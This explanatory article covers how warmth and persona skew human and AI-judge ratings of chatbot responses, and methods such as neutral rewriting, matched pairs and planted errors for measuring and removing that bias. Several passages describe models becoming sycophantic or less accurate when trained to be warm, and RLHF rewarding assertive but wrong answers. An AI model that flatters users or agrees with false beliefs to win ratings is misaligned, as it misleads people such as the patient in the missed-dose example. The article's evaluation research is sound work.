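# Neutralizing tone and persona before people rate AI responses

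## How tone and persona enter human ratings

In human evaluation of an AI system, people called raters or annotators choose which responses they prefer or score how good each one is. Developers depend on it because many chatbot requests, such as those for advice, explanations and summaries, have no answer key. Raters react to how a response sounds as well as to its content, so a friendly or confident response can score higher than its content deserves. Neutralizing tone and persona means trying to make the score reflect the content. An evaluator can rewrite the responses in a plain style, score them against written criteria, correct the scores statistically, or train the raters.

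### Collecting and using ratings

Human ratings of AI responses commonly use one of two formats. In pairwise choice, a rater reads two responses to the same question side by side and picks the better one or declares a tie. In scale rating, the rater scores each response, often from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), for overall quality or for one quality such as accuracy. Some evaluations instead ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response contains a factual error.

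Pairwise choices feed leaderboards, which rank models against each other. Many leaderboards have used the Elo system from chess. Each model carries a rating, and if models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0. After each comparison A's rating moves by K × (actual score − expected score), K being a constant that sets the size of the step. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 100 points gives about 0.64.

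Developers also use ratings as training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model to predict which responses raters will prefer, then adjust the chatbot to produce responses that this model scores highly. The chatbot therefore learns to produce whatever raters reward by mistake. Safety reviewers judge only whether a response is harmful, and a mistake lets a dangerous response pass.

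### Substance, manner and a missed dose

Suppose a user forgot a dose of medicine this morning and asks whether to take two tonight. The leaflet for this medicine instructs patients to skip a missed dose and never to double the next one. Response A reads, "No. Skip it and take the next dose at the usual time." Response B reads, "I'm so sorry, that's easily done on a busy morning, and I really care about you getting this right. Yes, take two tonight and you'll be back on track." B is kinder than the curt but correct A, but its advice is wrong and could hurt the user.

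The substance of a response is what it claims, advises, omits or does, which can be correct, complete or harmful. B's substance is the advice to take two doses. Manner is how the response delivers its substance, through tone, wording, length, formatting and persona. Persona is the character that a response presents through a name, first-person feelings, humour, or claims to care or be sincere, such as "I really care". Warmth is friendliness, empathy and encouragement in the wording. Warmth bias is the change in a rating of substance that warmth causes when the substance stays the same. For example, raters would show warmth bias if they gave A's correct advice a higher mark for accuracy after someone rewrote it in B's voice.

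Sycophancy is agreeing with or approving of the user more than the facts warrant. Sycophantic responses are often worded warmly, but it is their content that makes them sycophantic. If the user had announced a plan to double the dose, B's approval would have been sycophantic, and so would a bare "Yes". For this reason, experimenters have varied sycophancy and tone separately. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that, according to research, the risk is highest when people seek advice and are vulnerable or have much at stake, as in the missed-dose example.

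### Three routes from warmth to a higher score

The oldest explanation is the halo effect, in which a rater's favourable impression of one quality raises the scores given on others. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, using ratings of army officers by their superiors. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a textbook, reports his figures for 137 aviation cadets, all rated by one judge. Intelligence correlated .58 with leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. Intelligent cadets may well be better leaders, but there is much less reason to expect them to have better physiques, so the last correlation suggests that the judge's general opinion of each cadet influenced every rating.

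For *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) videotaped two staged interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He acted warm and friendly in one and cold and distant in the other. Students who watched the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who watched the cold one found them irritating. The students did not notice that his manner had influenced these judgments, so a rater's sincere report of being unbiased is weak evidence that tone had no effect.

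*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives evidence that halo effects influence judgements of fact, and not only of taste, when people rate AI responses. As an attention check, the study included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters should mark such a response down for relevance, but the mismatch does not make its facts less true, and raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. They still reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in the mismatched responses.

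A second route is inference, in which the rater takes warmth as a sign of competence or honesty and assumes, for example, that someone who cares this much must have checked the leaflet. *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* reports an experiment in which people who believed that a lecturer was warm judged him a more effective teacher than people who believed that he was cold. The experiment does not isolate this inference, because warmth may be part of good teaching and the paper discusses the result partly as a halo effect. Warmth is more closely linked to honesty. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent, and lists trustworthiness among the things warmth signals.

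Tone may also affect ratings through a third route, the effort raters put into checking. Raters take shortcuts, and factual accuracy is among the most laborious things to check. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and paid 60 pence for each pair of responses checked for errors. They put median pay at over £13 an hour. If that rate held for this task, raters typically spent under three minutes checking each pair for the whole list of error types. Agreement between raters, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. The experiment did not test whether raters look things up less often when an answer sounds kind, though this seems plausible.

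### What raters miss in flawed answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how much manner can outweigh substance by building answers with known flaws. They had GPT-4 write six kinds of answer to each of 40 general-knowledge questions: correct, with one minor factual error, with several minor errors, with several major errors, with spelling mistakes, and with grammatical mistakes. GPT-4 wrote each kind at about 100 words and again at about 50, making twelve answers per question. Where it had not produced the intended flaw, they edited the answer by hand. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

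Wu and Aji paired every kind of answer with every other kind in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 377 American crowdworkers with long records of accepted work judged them, and had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Twenty "experts", people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji then computed Elo ratings, treating each kind of answer as a separate model.

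| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical errors only, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The crowdworkers rated long answers with several major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.58 for the wrong answer. Experts reversed the order, rating the short correct answers 137 points higher, for an expected score of about 0.69. Asking the crowdworkers about accuracy separately hardly helped. On accuracy alone, short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with major errors scored 955.

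The expert ratings are rough because they rest on few comparisons, as few as 28 for some kinds of answer. A longer answer also usually contains more, so some of the preference for length reflects a judgement of substance. The crowdworkers' near-indifference to major errors is harder to justify. The experiment shows that they can overlook poor content when it is neatly written, and warmth bias depends on that kind of oversight. But the experiment did not vary friendliness, so it does not show how large the bias is.

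Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the responses directly. First, one group of raters gave 900 outputs overall scores, and another marked whether each output contained each of ten types of error. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer had the largest estimated effect, much larger than that of factual errors or of misrepresenting information in the user's request.

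In the second part, the three researchers gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Another pair of instructions varied the complexity of the language. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully marked a subset themselves to estimate the true rate. With no special instruction, the crowd found factual errors in 4.3% of outputs and the researchers in 20.3%. The figures were 7.1% and 12.5% for the cautious outputs, and 2.2% and 24.6% for the assertive ones. The assertive outputs had the most errors by the researchers' count, yet the crowd found the fewest in them. The crowd's error rate was more than half the researchers' for cautious outputs but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones.

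These outputs differed in substance as well as tone. The cautious ones tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, and the researchers do not claim that their own marks are strictly unbiased. Assertiveness is also distinct from warmth, since a warm response can be hesitant. The study is still relevant here because a change of tone altered raters' judgements of fact when they were asked only about fact.

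Early evidence suggests that RLHF passes raters' preference for assertiveness on to models. Assertiveness and overall quality scores correlated at 0.68, and Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this evidence as preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

Both studies used models from 2023. Current models are much better and make fewer errors, and the errors that remain are probably harder to spot than Floga. Raters' habits have less reason to have changed. Later work found a similar weakness in automated judges, the AI models that now do much of this rating. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that these judges put style ahead of factuality and safety, and that their preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety or world knowledge. This finding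 is not evidence about people, but it does mean that replacing human raters with a model would not solve the problem.

### Whether warm responses are less accurate

A preference for warm responses would distort scores even if warmth were unrelated to accuracy. If warm responses are wrong more often, the preference also pushes leaderboards and training towards wrong answers.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They took 3,667 responses from 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o rewrite each response to be warmer while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the models on the rewritten responses. Both the original and the warmer models answered questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

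Error rates rose on all four sets, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, after allowing for differences between tasks and models, was 7.43 points. It was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 when the user stated a false belief ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London"). In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study, most models dismiss the idea that coughing helps in a heart attack, while a warmer one may call coughing "an interesting response".

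To check whether any extra training would do this damage, the researchers fine-tuned three of the larger models on the same conversations in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were lower than the warm models' throughout. Warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, produced a weaker and less consistent version of the effect.

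One weakness of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a 2025 preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, is that its training examples may have taught some agreement along with the warm tone. The rewriting instructions, reproduced in the preprint, call for the voice of a "closest and most supportive friend" who validates the user's feelings, and validating a feeling can turn into validating a belief.

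Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (October 2026) disputed the conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They attribute the result to distribution shift, meaning that training on chat logs moves a model away from the kind of task researchers then test it on, whatever the tone of the logs. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on warm rewrites and, separately, on the original responses as a control.

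On many tests, training on the unaltered responses lowered scores as much as training on the warm rewrites, or more. Llama's score on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with both the originals and the rewrites. DeepSeek's score on school mathematics dropped from 0.82 to 0.55 with the originals and to 0.59 with the rewrites. When Shi and colleagues instead trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks, warm training barely changed TruthfulQA scores.

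Their own results still suggest that warmth is partly responsible, though. In that last experiment, warm training lowered all three models' scores on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, from 0.50 to 0.27, from 0.31 to 0.22 and from 0.68 to 0.55. A version trained on the same questions with the tone fitted to the task did better than the warm version each time. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without any training, cut its trivia score from 0.732 to 0.620, so distribution shift from training cannot explain that drop. The effect is not uniform, since the same instruction raised Llama's mathematics score. The sycophancy results do not single out warmth. Before any of this training, the three models resisted sycophancy in only about 4 to 6% of cases. Warm training on the chat logs lowered that rate for all three, but training on the original responses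 lowered it further for two of them, and warm training on the examples that resembled the test tasks lowered it for none.

The two papers may conflict less than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on larger models, and the only model in their study that lost general knowledge was the smallest, which was the only size Shi and colleagues trained. The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues posed the misconception and medical questions as multiple choice, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had models write out answers, and a model can soften a correction more easily when it writes freely. The best way to settle the question would be to run a control with unrewritten text on large models that write out their answers.

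For now, the safer reading is that warmth can lower accuracy in some models and on some tasks, and that part of the accuracy lost after training a model to be warm comes from the training itself rather than the warmth. Whatever the cause, researchers cannot use ordinary responses to measure how far warmth misleads raters, because the warmer responses may also be wrong more often. They need pairs of responses that give identical advice and differ only in warmth.

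## Deciding what to remove and measuring the bias first

To produce two responses that differ only in warmth, an evaluator must first decide which words count as warmth and which count as advice. All four methods of neutralizing depend on that decision, so the evaluator should write it down before choosing a method. The evaluator should then measure how much warmth sways the people who will rate the responses. If it barely sways them, the evaluator can skip neutralizing, because every method costs money and can remove information about quality along with the tone.

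### What a high score should mean

The written decision can begin with one sentence on what a high score means. In the missed-dose example, it might be "A patient who followed this response would be safe." Sympathy doesn't make the patient safer, so it should earn no points. If the sentence were "A worried patient would be glad to get this response", sympathy would count, and removing it would make the evaluation invalid. A service for bereaved people might reasonably prefer the second definition.

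Some features are then easy to sort. Emoji, greetings and cheerfulness are manner, while claims and warnings are substance. Approval of what the user did or plans to do is also substance, however friendly it sounds. Replying "Good call" to a patient who has just taken two tablets amounts to claiming that two tablets are safe.

Published work does not always keep approval apart from flattery. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, define sycophancy as agreeing with or validating the user's opinions. Yet in their illustration the user merely asks about the benefits of exercise, and the altered answer praises the user for asking. A rater who prefers that answer likes flattery, which is manner, and has not shown any readiness to accept a false belief. (The questions in their experiment did express opinions.)

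Other features can go either way, and the evaluator has to look at each instance. These examples all answer the missed-dose question.

| Feature | Mostly manner | Carries information |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "I'd maybe just skip it, if that's OK." | "Skip it, unless your doctor gave you other instructions." |
| Apology | "I'm so sorry, that's easily done." | "I'm sorry, I told you earlier to take two, and that was wrong." |
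| Explanation | "Skip it, because your health matters." | "Skip it, because two doses together could make you faint." |
| Length | The same advice three times over | A further sentence on what to do after two missed doses |
| Order of emphasis | Good wishes at the start or at the end | The warning in the first line or below a paragraph of sympathy |

Hedges matter because a response that admits doubt is better than one that is certain on weak evidence, and raters can't tell the two apart if an editor deletes every hedge. If the editor removes an apology that corrects earlier advice, the user may keep following that advice. A real explanation lets the user notice when the advice does not apply and gives the rater something to check. Extra length can be padding or content, so it is better to count distinct claims than words. Order is the easiest to overlook. Reordering a response can preserve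 every claim and still change what a patient does after reading only the first line.

A simple test for a doubtful phrase is to delete it and ask whether the user would then know or do anything different. Before anyone has seen a rating, two people can apply the test separately to a few dozen responses, compare results and write rules to settle their disagreements. Where they cannot agree, they should keep the phrase, because any tone or persona left in will show up later as measurable bias, while lost information may go unnoticed.

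### Two kinds of test pair

Ordinary responses differ in length as well as accuracy, which is another reason not to measure warmth bias on them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses human preference data in which the chosen responses were slightly more often joyful or loving in tone than the rejected ones, but also slightly longer. To measure bias, the evaluator therefore has to create matched pairs of responses, which have the same substance but differ in manner. The evaluator also needs planted-error pairs, which differ by a known flaw in substance, to measure whether raters still detect quality.

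Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, combined the two in a benchmark, SciStyleBench. They took 600 research ideas from conference papers and produced 15 variants of each, mostly by having a model rewrite the text. Three are controls: the original, a paraphrase and a plain version without rhetoric. Five change only the style, making the idea sound wordier, grander, more confident, more novel or more practical. Three change the substance, by removing the support for the idea, adding a logical weakness or adding real information. The last four combine changes, for example by stating flawed reasoning with great confidence. The benchmark tested AI judges, but the design would suit human raters too. A test of warmth would need only a paraphrase, a plain version and a warm version of each correct response, and a plain and a warm version of a flawed one.

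The paraphrase is a control, because raters may react to any rewriting at all. Ji and colleagues use it in their Style Bias Index, which subtracts the paraphrase's change in score from the styled version's change, both measured against the plain version, and averages the absolute results. The plain score cancels out, so the index is the average absolute difference between the styled version's score and the paraphrase's. Taking absolute values counts random variation as bias and hides whether the style raised or lowered the score. Because human ratings are noisy, an evaluator should keep the direction of the difference, as a simple win rate does.

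### Making matched pairs

The quickest way to make a matched pair is to have a language model change the tone of a finished response. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the prompt they used to make answers cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. They told the model to change the tone but keep the content, length and conclusion the same. For warmth, an evaluator could replace "cheerful" with "friendly and encouraging" and tell the model not to approve of anything the original doesn't.

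However, a rewrite usually changes more than the tone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors when it changes the sentiment of a text. Raters who compare the rewrite with the original may therefore be choosing the cleaner spelling. To prevent this, the model makes a plain response warm, then makes the warm version plain again, and raters see and compare only the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling, so spelling cannot affect the choice.

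Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer on average if the unwanted changes don't depend on whether the model is adding or removing the feature, and if their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's own effect. They developed the method for the models that predict human preferences in RLHF, and the effects may not add this way in scores given by people.

Length is likely to violate the assumption about direction, because a model adds words when it adds warmth and cuts them when it removes warmth. Correcting for this afterwards is difficult. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite wrong answers in ways that might mislead AI judges. One judge, a Llama model, made errors on 24.9% of the original pairs and 46.4% of the rewritten ones. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length, the error rate was 27.9%.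 They conclude that length does not explain the effect, since some of the increase remained. But most of the increase disappeared, and cutting an answer short also removes the content at the end, so the test cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the lost content.

It is better to control for length when selecting responses, as *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) does. An evaluator can also pad the plain version. Ye and colleagues also give a prompt for this, which has the model add relevant but redundant sentences and no new information. If raters still prefer the warm version to a plain one of equal length, length does not explain their preference.

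Then someone has to check that the versions have the same substance. Ji and colleagues had two annotators compare 320 sampled variants with their sources, and the annotators judged that 93.1% had kept the substance. Heavier styling changed the substance more often. Of 40 paraphrases, 97.5% passed, against 87.5% of 40 variants that combined vision, novelty and practical promise. At the overall failure rate, about 14 of an evaluator's 200 warm rewrites would differ in substance from their sources, enough to shift a win rate by a few points. With 200 pairs, it is practical to check every one. Two people list the claims, warnings and approvals in each version, and the evaluator discards any pair whose lists differ. The two checkers should also confirm that the warm version sounds warmer, because otherwise a 50% win rate would not show that raters are unbiased.

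### Showing the pairs to raters

Raters may favour whichever response they read first, so a random half should see the warm version first and the rest should see it second. The evaluator should also hide where each response came from. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), an experiment on literary style, people chose the AI-written passage 47.8% of the time when it was labelled correctly and 61.5% of the time when it was labelled as human-written. Mixing the test pairs with ordinary ones makes it harder for raters to guess that tone is being studied.

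The wording of the question also matters, so raters should answer "Which response gives safer advice?" rather than "Which do you prefer?" Even then, a forced choice between equal answers can exaggerate the bias. A rater who sees no difference in the advice may choose by tone, even if any real difference would have outweighed it. Allowing ties, each worth half a win, reduces this problem. Another option is to have one group rate the warm version's accuracy on a scale and a second group rate the plain version's, so nobody sees both.

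Showing raters a few pairs twice without any change is useful because it measures how often they contradict themselves anyway. When Ye and colleagues did this with six AI judges on factual questions, the judges repeated their verdict at least 97% of the time. When the researchers made the better answer cheerful, the judges repeated their verdict only 61% to 80% of the time. Cheerfulness evidently counted against an answer, whereas one would expect people to favor it.

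People and AI judges also differed when Bharadwaj and colleagues showed matched pairs to both. The AI judges preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, and people preferred it in about 50%. An evaluator can therefore construct pairs the way these benchmarks do but has to measure the bias on human raters. The human figure comes from only 100 pairs, each decided by the majority of three judgments, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

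### Planting errors

To make a planted-error pair, the evaluator takes a correct response and changes one thing that matters, leaving the tone and length alone. For example, the evaluator can change "Skip it" to "take two tonight" or delete the warning against doubling. When raters should follow the reasoning, Ye and colleagues provide a prompt that makes the reasoning illogical but keeps the conclusion and style.

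The errors need to be moderately hard to catch. If raters catch 99% of them, as they might with a recommendation of "Floga", a method could make their judgment much worse before anyone noticed. If raters catch 52%, there is hardly any signal to lose. A small pilot can identify a set of errors that raters catch perhaps 70% to 85% of the time.

The flaw also has to be real. Lai and colleagues found that 6.6% of the supposedly wrong answers in their source material matched the correct answer before rewriting, and 8.5% did afterward. At least two annotators independently confirmed each pair in the published benchmark, and two more reviewed any disagreement. The researchers discarded 163 of 1,341 pairs because the two answers were equivalent.

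An evaluator who plants errors in both warm and plain responses can use the same pairs to measure bias and signal. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to study language in *Fairness or Fluency?*. AI judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language, and the researchers varied which was correct. They measured preference for English by taking the judges' accuracy when the correct answer was in English and subtracting their accuracy when it was in the other language. The equivalent measure for warmth is accuracy when the warm answer is correct minus accuracy when the plain one is correct. Unbiased raters would be equally accurate in both cases. Because every pair has a right answer, a difference would mean that tone affected raters' accuracy, rather than only breaking ties between equally good answers.

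### Bias removed and signal lost

Let w be the share of matched pairs in which the warm version wins, and c the share of planted-error pairs in which the correct response wins. The evaluator measures both before applying a method and again after. To compare them, it helps to convert the shares to log-odds:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A share of 50% has log-odds of 0, and each further step in log-odds takes more percentage points near 50% than near 100%. Elo ratings use the same scale in different units, with 100 points equal to about 0.58. The two measures are then

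bias removed = 1 − log-odds(w after) / log-odds(w before)

signal lost = 1 − log-odds(c after) / log-odds(c before)

The following figures are invented. An evaluator has 200 matched pairs and 200 planted-error pairs. Each pair gets one judgment before the evaluator applies a method and one from a different rater afterward. The standard error of a log-odds is 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

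| | Share of wins (95% interval) | Log-odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm version, before | 64% (57 to 70) | 0.58 (0.29 to 0.86) |
| Warm version, after | 54% (47 to 61) | 0.16 (−0.12 to 0.44) |
| Correct response, before | 75% (69 to 81) | 1.10 (0.78 to 1.42) |
| Correct response, after | 71% (64 to 77) | 0.90 (0.59 to 1.20) |

Neutralizing removes 1 − 0.16/0.58, or about 72%, of the bias and loses 1 − 0.90/1.10, or about 18%, of the signal. Warmth was worth 100 Elo points before neutralizing and is worth 28 after.

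Both results are promising but imprecise, because each is a ratio of uncertain numbers. Fieller's method, a standard way to put an interval around such a ratio, gives a range of 4% to 122% for the bias removed, where a figure above 100% means that raters now favour the plain version. For the signal, the range runs from a 50% loss to a 28% gain. The evaluator can only just claim that the bias fell, and can't tell whether raters got worse at spotting errors. If the initial bias had been close to zero, the ratio would be useless, and it would be better to report the log-odds themselves.

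With warm and plain versions of each error, the evaluator can measure the signal and the bias together. The signal is the average of two log-odds of a correct choice, one for when the correct response is warm and one for when it is plain. The bias is half the difference between them. If the two effects add, the raters in this example would initially have picked the correct response 84% of the time when it was the warm one and 63% of the time when it was the plain one.

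### How many judgments to collect

A warm win rate of 54% on 200 pairs means 108 wins. In 200 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads differs from 100 by at least 8 about 29% of the time. The evaluator therefore can't conclude that any bias remains, or rule it out, since the confidence interval runs up to 61%.

With 600 judgments, an observed 54% would just differ from 50% at the usual 5% level. But if the true rate is 54%, about half of all samples come out lower than that, and the evaluator would miss the bias half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the number needed is

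n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.54 × 0.46)) / 0.04)² ≈ 1,225

where 1.96 sets the 5% level, 0.842 sets the 80% chance and 0.04 is the distance from 50%. Detecting the change in signal takes even more, because both ends of the comparison are uncertain. To tell 75% from 71% with the same chance of success, the evaluator needs about 1,930 judgments before and another 1,930 after.

These numbers are correct only if the judgments are independent. Three raters who judge the same pair will tend to agree, partly because they are reacting to the same peculiarities, so their judgments provide less information than one judgment on each of three pairs. The usual correction is to multiply the number of judgments needed by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of raters per pair and ρ is the correlation between their judgments. With three raters and a correlation of 0.3, the evaluator needs 1,960 judgments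 instead of 1,225, on about 650 pairs.

Few evaluators will make that many pairs. They can instead decide in advance how much bias to tolerate, say a warm win rate of 55%, and collect enough judgments to rule out anything larger. If the observed rate is exactly 50%, about 385 independent judgments bring the upper end of the interval down to 55%.

### When warm responses stop winning

The fall from 64% to 54% could also come from inattentive raters. If raters chose at random on five pairs out of seven and judged the rest as before, the warm version would win 54% of the time. They would also pick the correct response in only 57% of planted-error pairs, and 74% of the signal would be lost. Without planted-error pairs, an evaluator could not tell whether the raters had become less biased or less attentive.

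Ji and colleagues found an AI judge with this fault. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, had a Style Bias Index of only 0.078 when it read each idea alongside a fixed set of papers from the same field. The average for four general-purpose judges was 0.566. But OpenReviewer never scored a stronger idea above a weaker one in that setting. Its scores were all nearly the same, so neither style nor quality affected them much.

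A method can also overcorrect, biasing raters against the style they used to favor. In another test, Ji and colleagues had a strong model label the style of each idea and warn the judges about it. The judges then preferred a strong idea in plain prose to a weak one in persuasive prose 85% of the time, up from 55%. But their Style Bias Index rose to 0.999, which the researchers attributed to overcorrection. Human raters who have learned to distrust friendliness might overcorrect too. If the warm version's win rate fell from 64% to 40%, the formula would put the bias removed at 170%, even though the method had replaced a bias toward warmth with a bias against it.

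On ordinary responses, there is no target win rate for the warm ones, because they may deserve to win more or less than half the time. A drop in their win rate could therefore reflect either better or worse judgment. The correct win rate is 50% only on matched pairs.

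## Rewriting responses into a neutral style

The most direct way to keep tone from influencing ratings is to remove it from the responses. An editor or a language model produces a neutral rewrite of each response, meant to keep the substance and remove the tone and persona, and raters see only the rewrite. The evaluator has to decide how much to change and then check that the advice is still the same.

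### Four depths of rewriting

The table shows response B from the missed-dose example rewritten at four depths, from lightest to heaviest. Each depth includes the changes from those above it. The example assumes that a chat app displayed the response under the name "Rosie" and put the advice in bold, so that the lighter rewrites have something to remove.

| Depth | What raters see |
|---|---|
| Hide names and source labels | I'm so sorry, that's easily done on a busy morning, and I really care about you getting this right. Yes, **take two tonight** and you'll be back on track. |
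| Strip formatting and filler | Yes, take two tonight and you'll be back on track. |
| Rewrite every sentence in a neutral voice | Take two doses tonight. This will make up for the missed dose. |
| Reduce to a list of plain claims | (1) The patient should take two doses tonight. (2) Two doses tonight will make up for the missed one. |

B is wrong at every depth, and the rewrite must preserve that error. If an editor changed "take two" to "skip it", raters would credit the model with the editor's knowledge.

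The more an editor changes a response, the more they have to interpret it. They can delete a name without understanding the response, but to rewrite B's last sentence, they must decide whether "you'll be back on track" is encouragement or a claim that two doses make up for the missed one. If they delete it as encouragement, they also remove one of B's two errors.

A list of claims contains the least tone, but it can separate advice from its conditions. "Skip it, unless your doctor gave you other instructions" has to stay one item, because "skip it" alone is different advice. Raters might also prefer a response because its list is longer. Response A yields three claims (don't take two, skip the missed dose, take the next one at the usual time) and B only two. An evaluator can also score the listed claims one by one, which is a form of rubric scoring.

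### Removing only the labels

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, did little to neutralize the responses beyond hiding their source. They took 195 questions from a medical forum on Reddit, each with a doctor's reply, and put the same questions to ChatGPT. They deleted revealing statements such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", labeled the answers response 1 and response 2, and randomized their order. Three health professionals judged each pair, preferring the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 judgments. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors'.

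Length alone was nearly enough to identify the source. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52. Three quarters of the doctors' answers had 62 words or fewer, while three quarters of the chatbot's had 168 or more. The style also differed. When someone had splashed bleach in an eye, the doctor began, "Sounds like you will be fine," and the chatbot began by saying it was sorry to hear it. The judges were among the paper's own authors, so they presumably knew that each pair contained a chatbot's answer. Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* concludes that the judges could probably tell which answer was the chatbot's in at least some cases, and adds that they never assessed accuracy.

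Warmth may have decided some of the choices. For a question from a runner who had hit their head on a metal bar, the three judges rated the doctor's answer higher on average for quality of information (4.67 out of 5, against 4.33 for the chatbot's) and the chatbot's answer higher for empathy (4.67, against 2.33 for the doctor's). All three preferred the chatbot's answer. Warmth bias would produce this pattern, but a single case can't show how often it happened.

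Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, removed the same kind of sentence from answers to 70 questions sent to a German hospital's drug information centre. To check whether this hid the source, they also assessed how many of ChatGPT's answers their three evaluators could identify. All three evaluators preferred the doctors' answers, so evaluators do not always favour chatbots in comparisons of this kind.

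An experiment with the Reddit answers separates the effect of the author label from the effect of the text. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, used 65 of the questions and had 1,454 people rate one answer each. The researchers randomly varied whether the doctor or the chatbot had written the answer, and which of the two they named as its author. The average quality ratings, out of 5, were as follows.

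| | Labelled as a doctor's | Labelled as a chatbot's |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's text | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| Doctor's text | 3.22 | 3.10 |

Changing the label moved the rating by 0.12 to 0.25 points, while changing the text moved it by 0.84 to 0.97. Hiding the source is easy and removes a bias, but here it would have left most of the rating difference between the answers.

Some of that difference was deserved, because coders who did not know who wrote each answer found more medical information and more encouragement to seek follow-up care in the chatbot's answers. They also found more reassurance and more validation of feelings. A good neutral rewrite would remove the reassurance and validation and keep the information and follow-up advice. If Ayers and colleagues had rewritten both sets of answers this way, they would have measured how much of the chatbot's lead came from content.

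### Stripping formatting and filler

Formatting is the easiest thing to standardize without changing the words. Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, collected 90 answers about recovery from back surgery, 30 each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Kara gave them all the same font, spacing and heading style, and Işık checked the results against the originals. Three surgeons who were not authors then rated them. Keeping the wording intact meant there was little risk of changing the substance. The two researchers sensibly measured readability on the original texts, because scores on edited text would partly reflect the editing.

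However, the responses kept each model's lists, headings and paragraphs. They also kept their original lengths, which averaged 294 words for ChatGPT and 462 and 445 for the other two models. A surgeon who read all 90 responses could therefore learn to recognize a model without knowing its name.

Deleting filler removes more of a response's manner, but people disagree about what counts as filler. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with oncologists on 4,257 consultations. To hide which replies came from the chatbot, they deleted its disclaimers and recommendations to seek professional medical advice, and changed nothing else. Three oncologists then rated the replies for completeness, accuracy and safety.

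Chatbots often recommend seeing a doctor by default, which reveals the source of the reply, but the recommendation can also be the most important sentence in it. If a patient has already taken a double dose, "call your doctor if you feel faint" is advice the patient can act on, and a response without it is less safe. Deleting such advice only from the chatbot's replies could lower the chatbot's safety score. It could also raise its accuracy score by removing a referral that raters would have thought unnecessary. The deletion test from the previous section distinguishes a specific warning, which changes what the patient knows or does, from a line like "I can't give medical advice," which usually doesn't.

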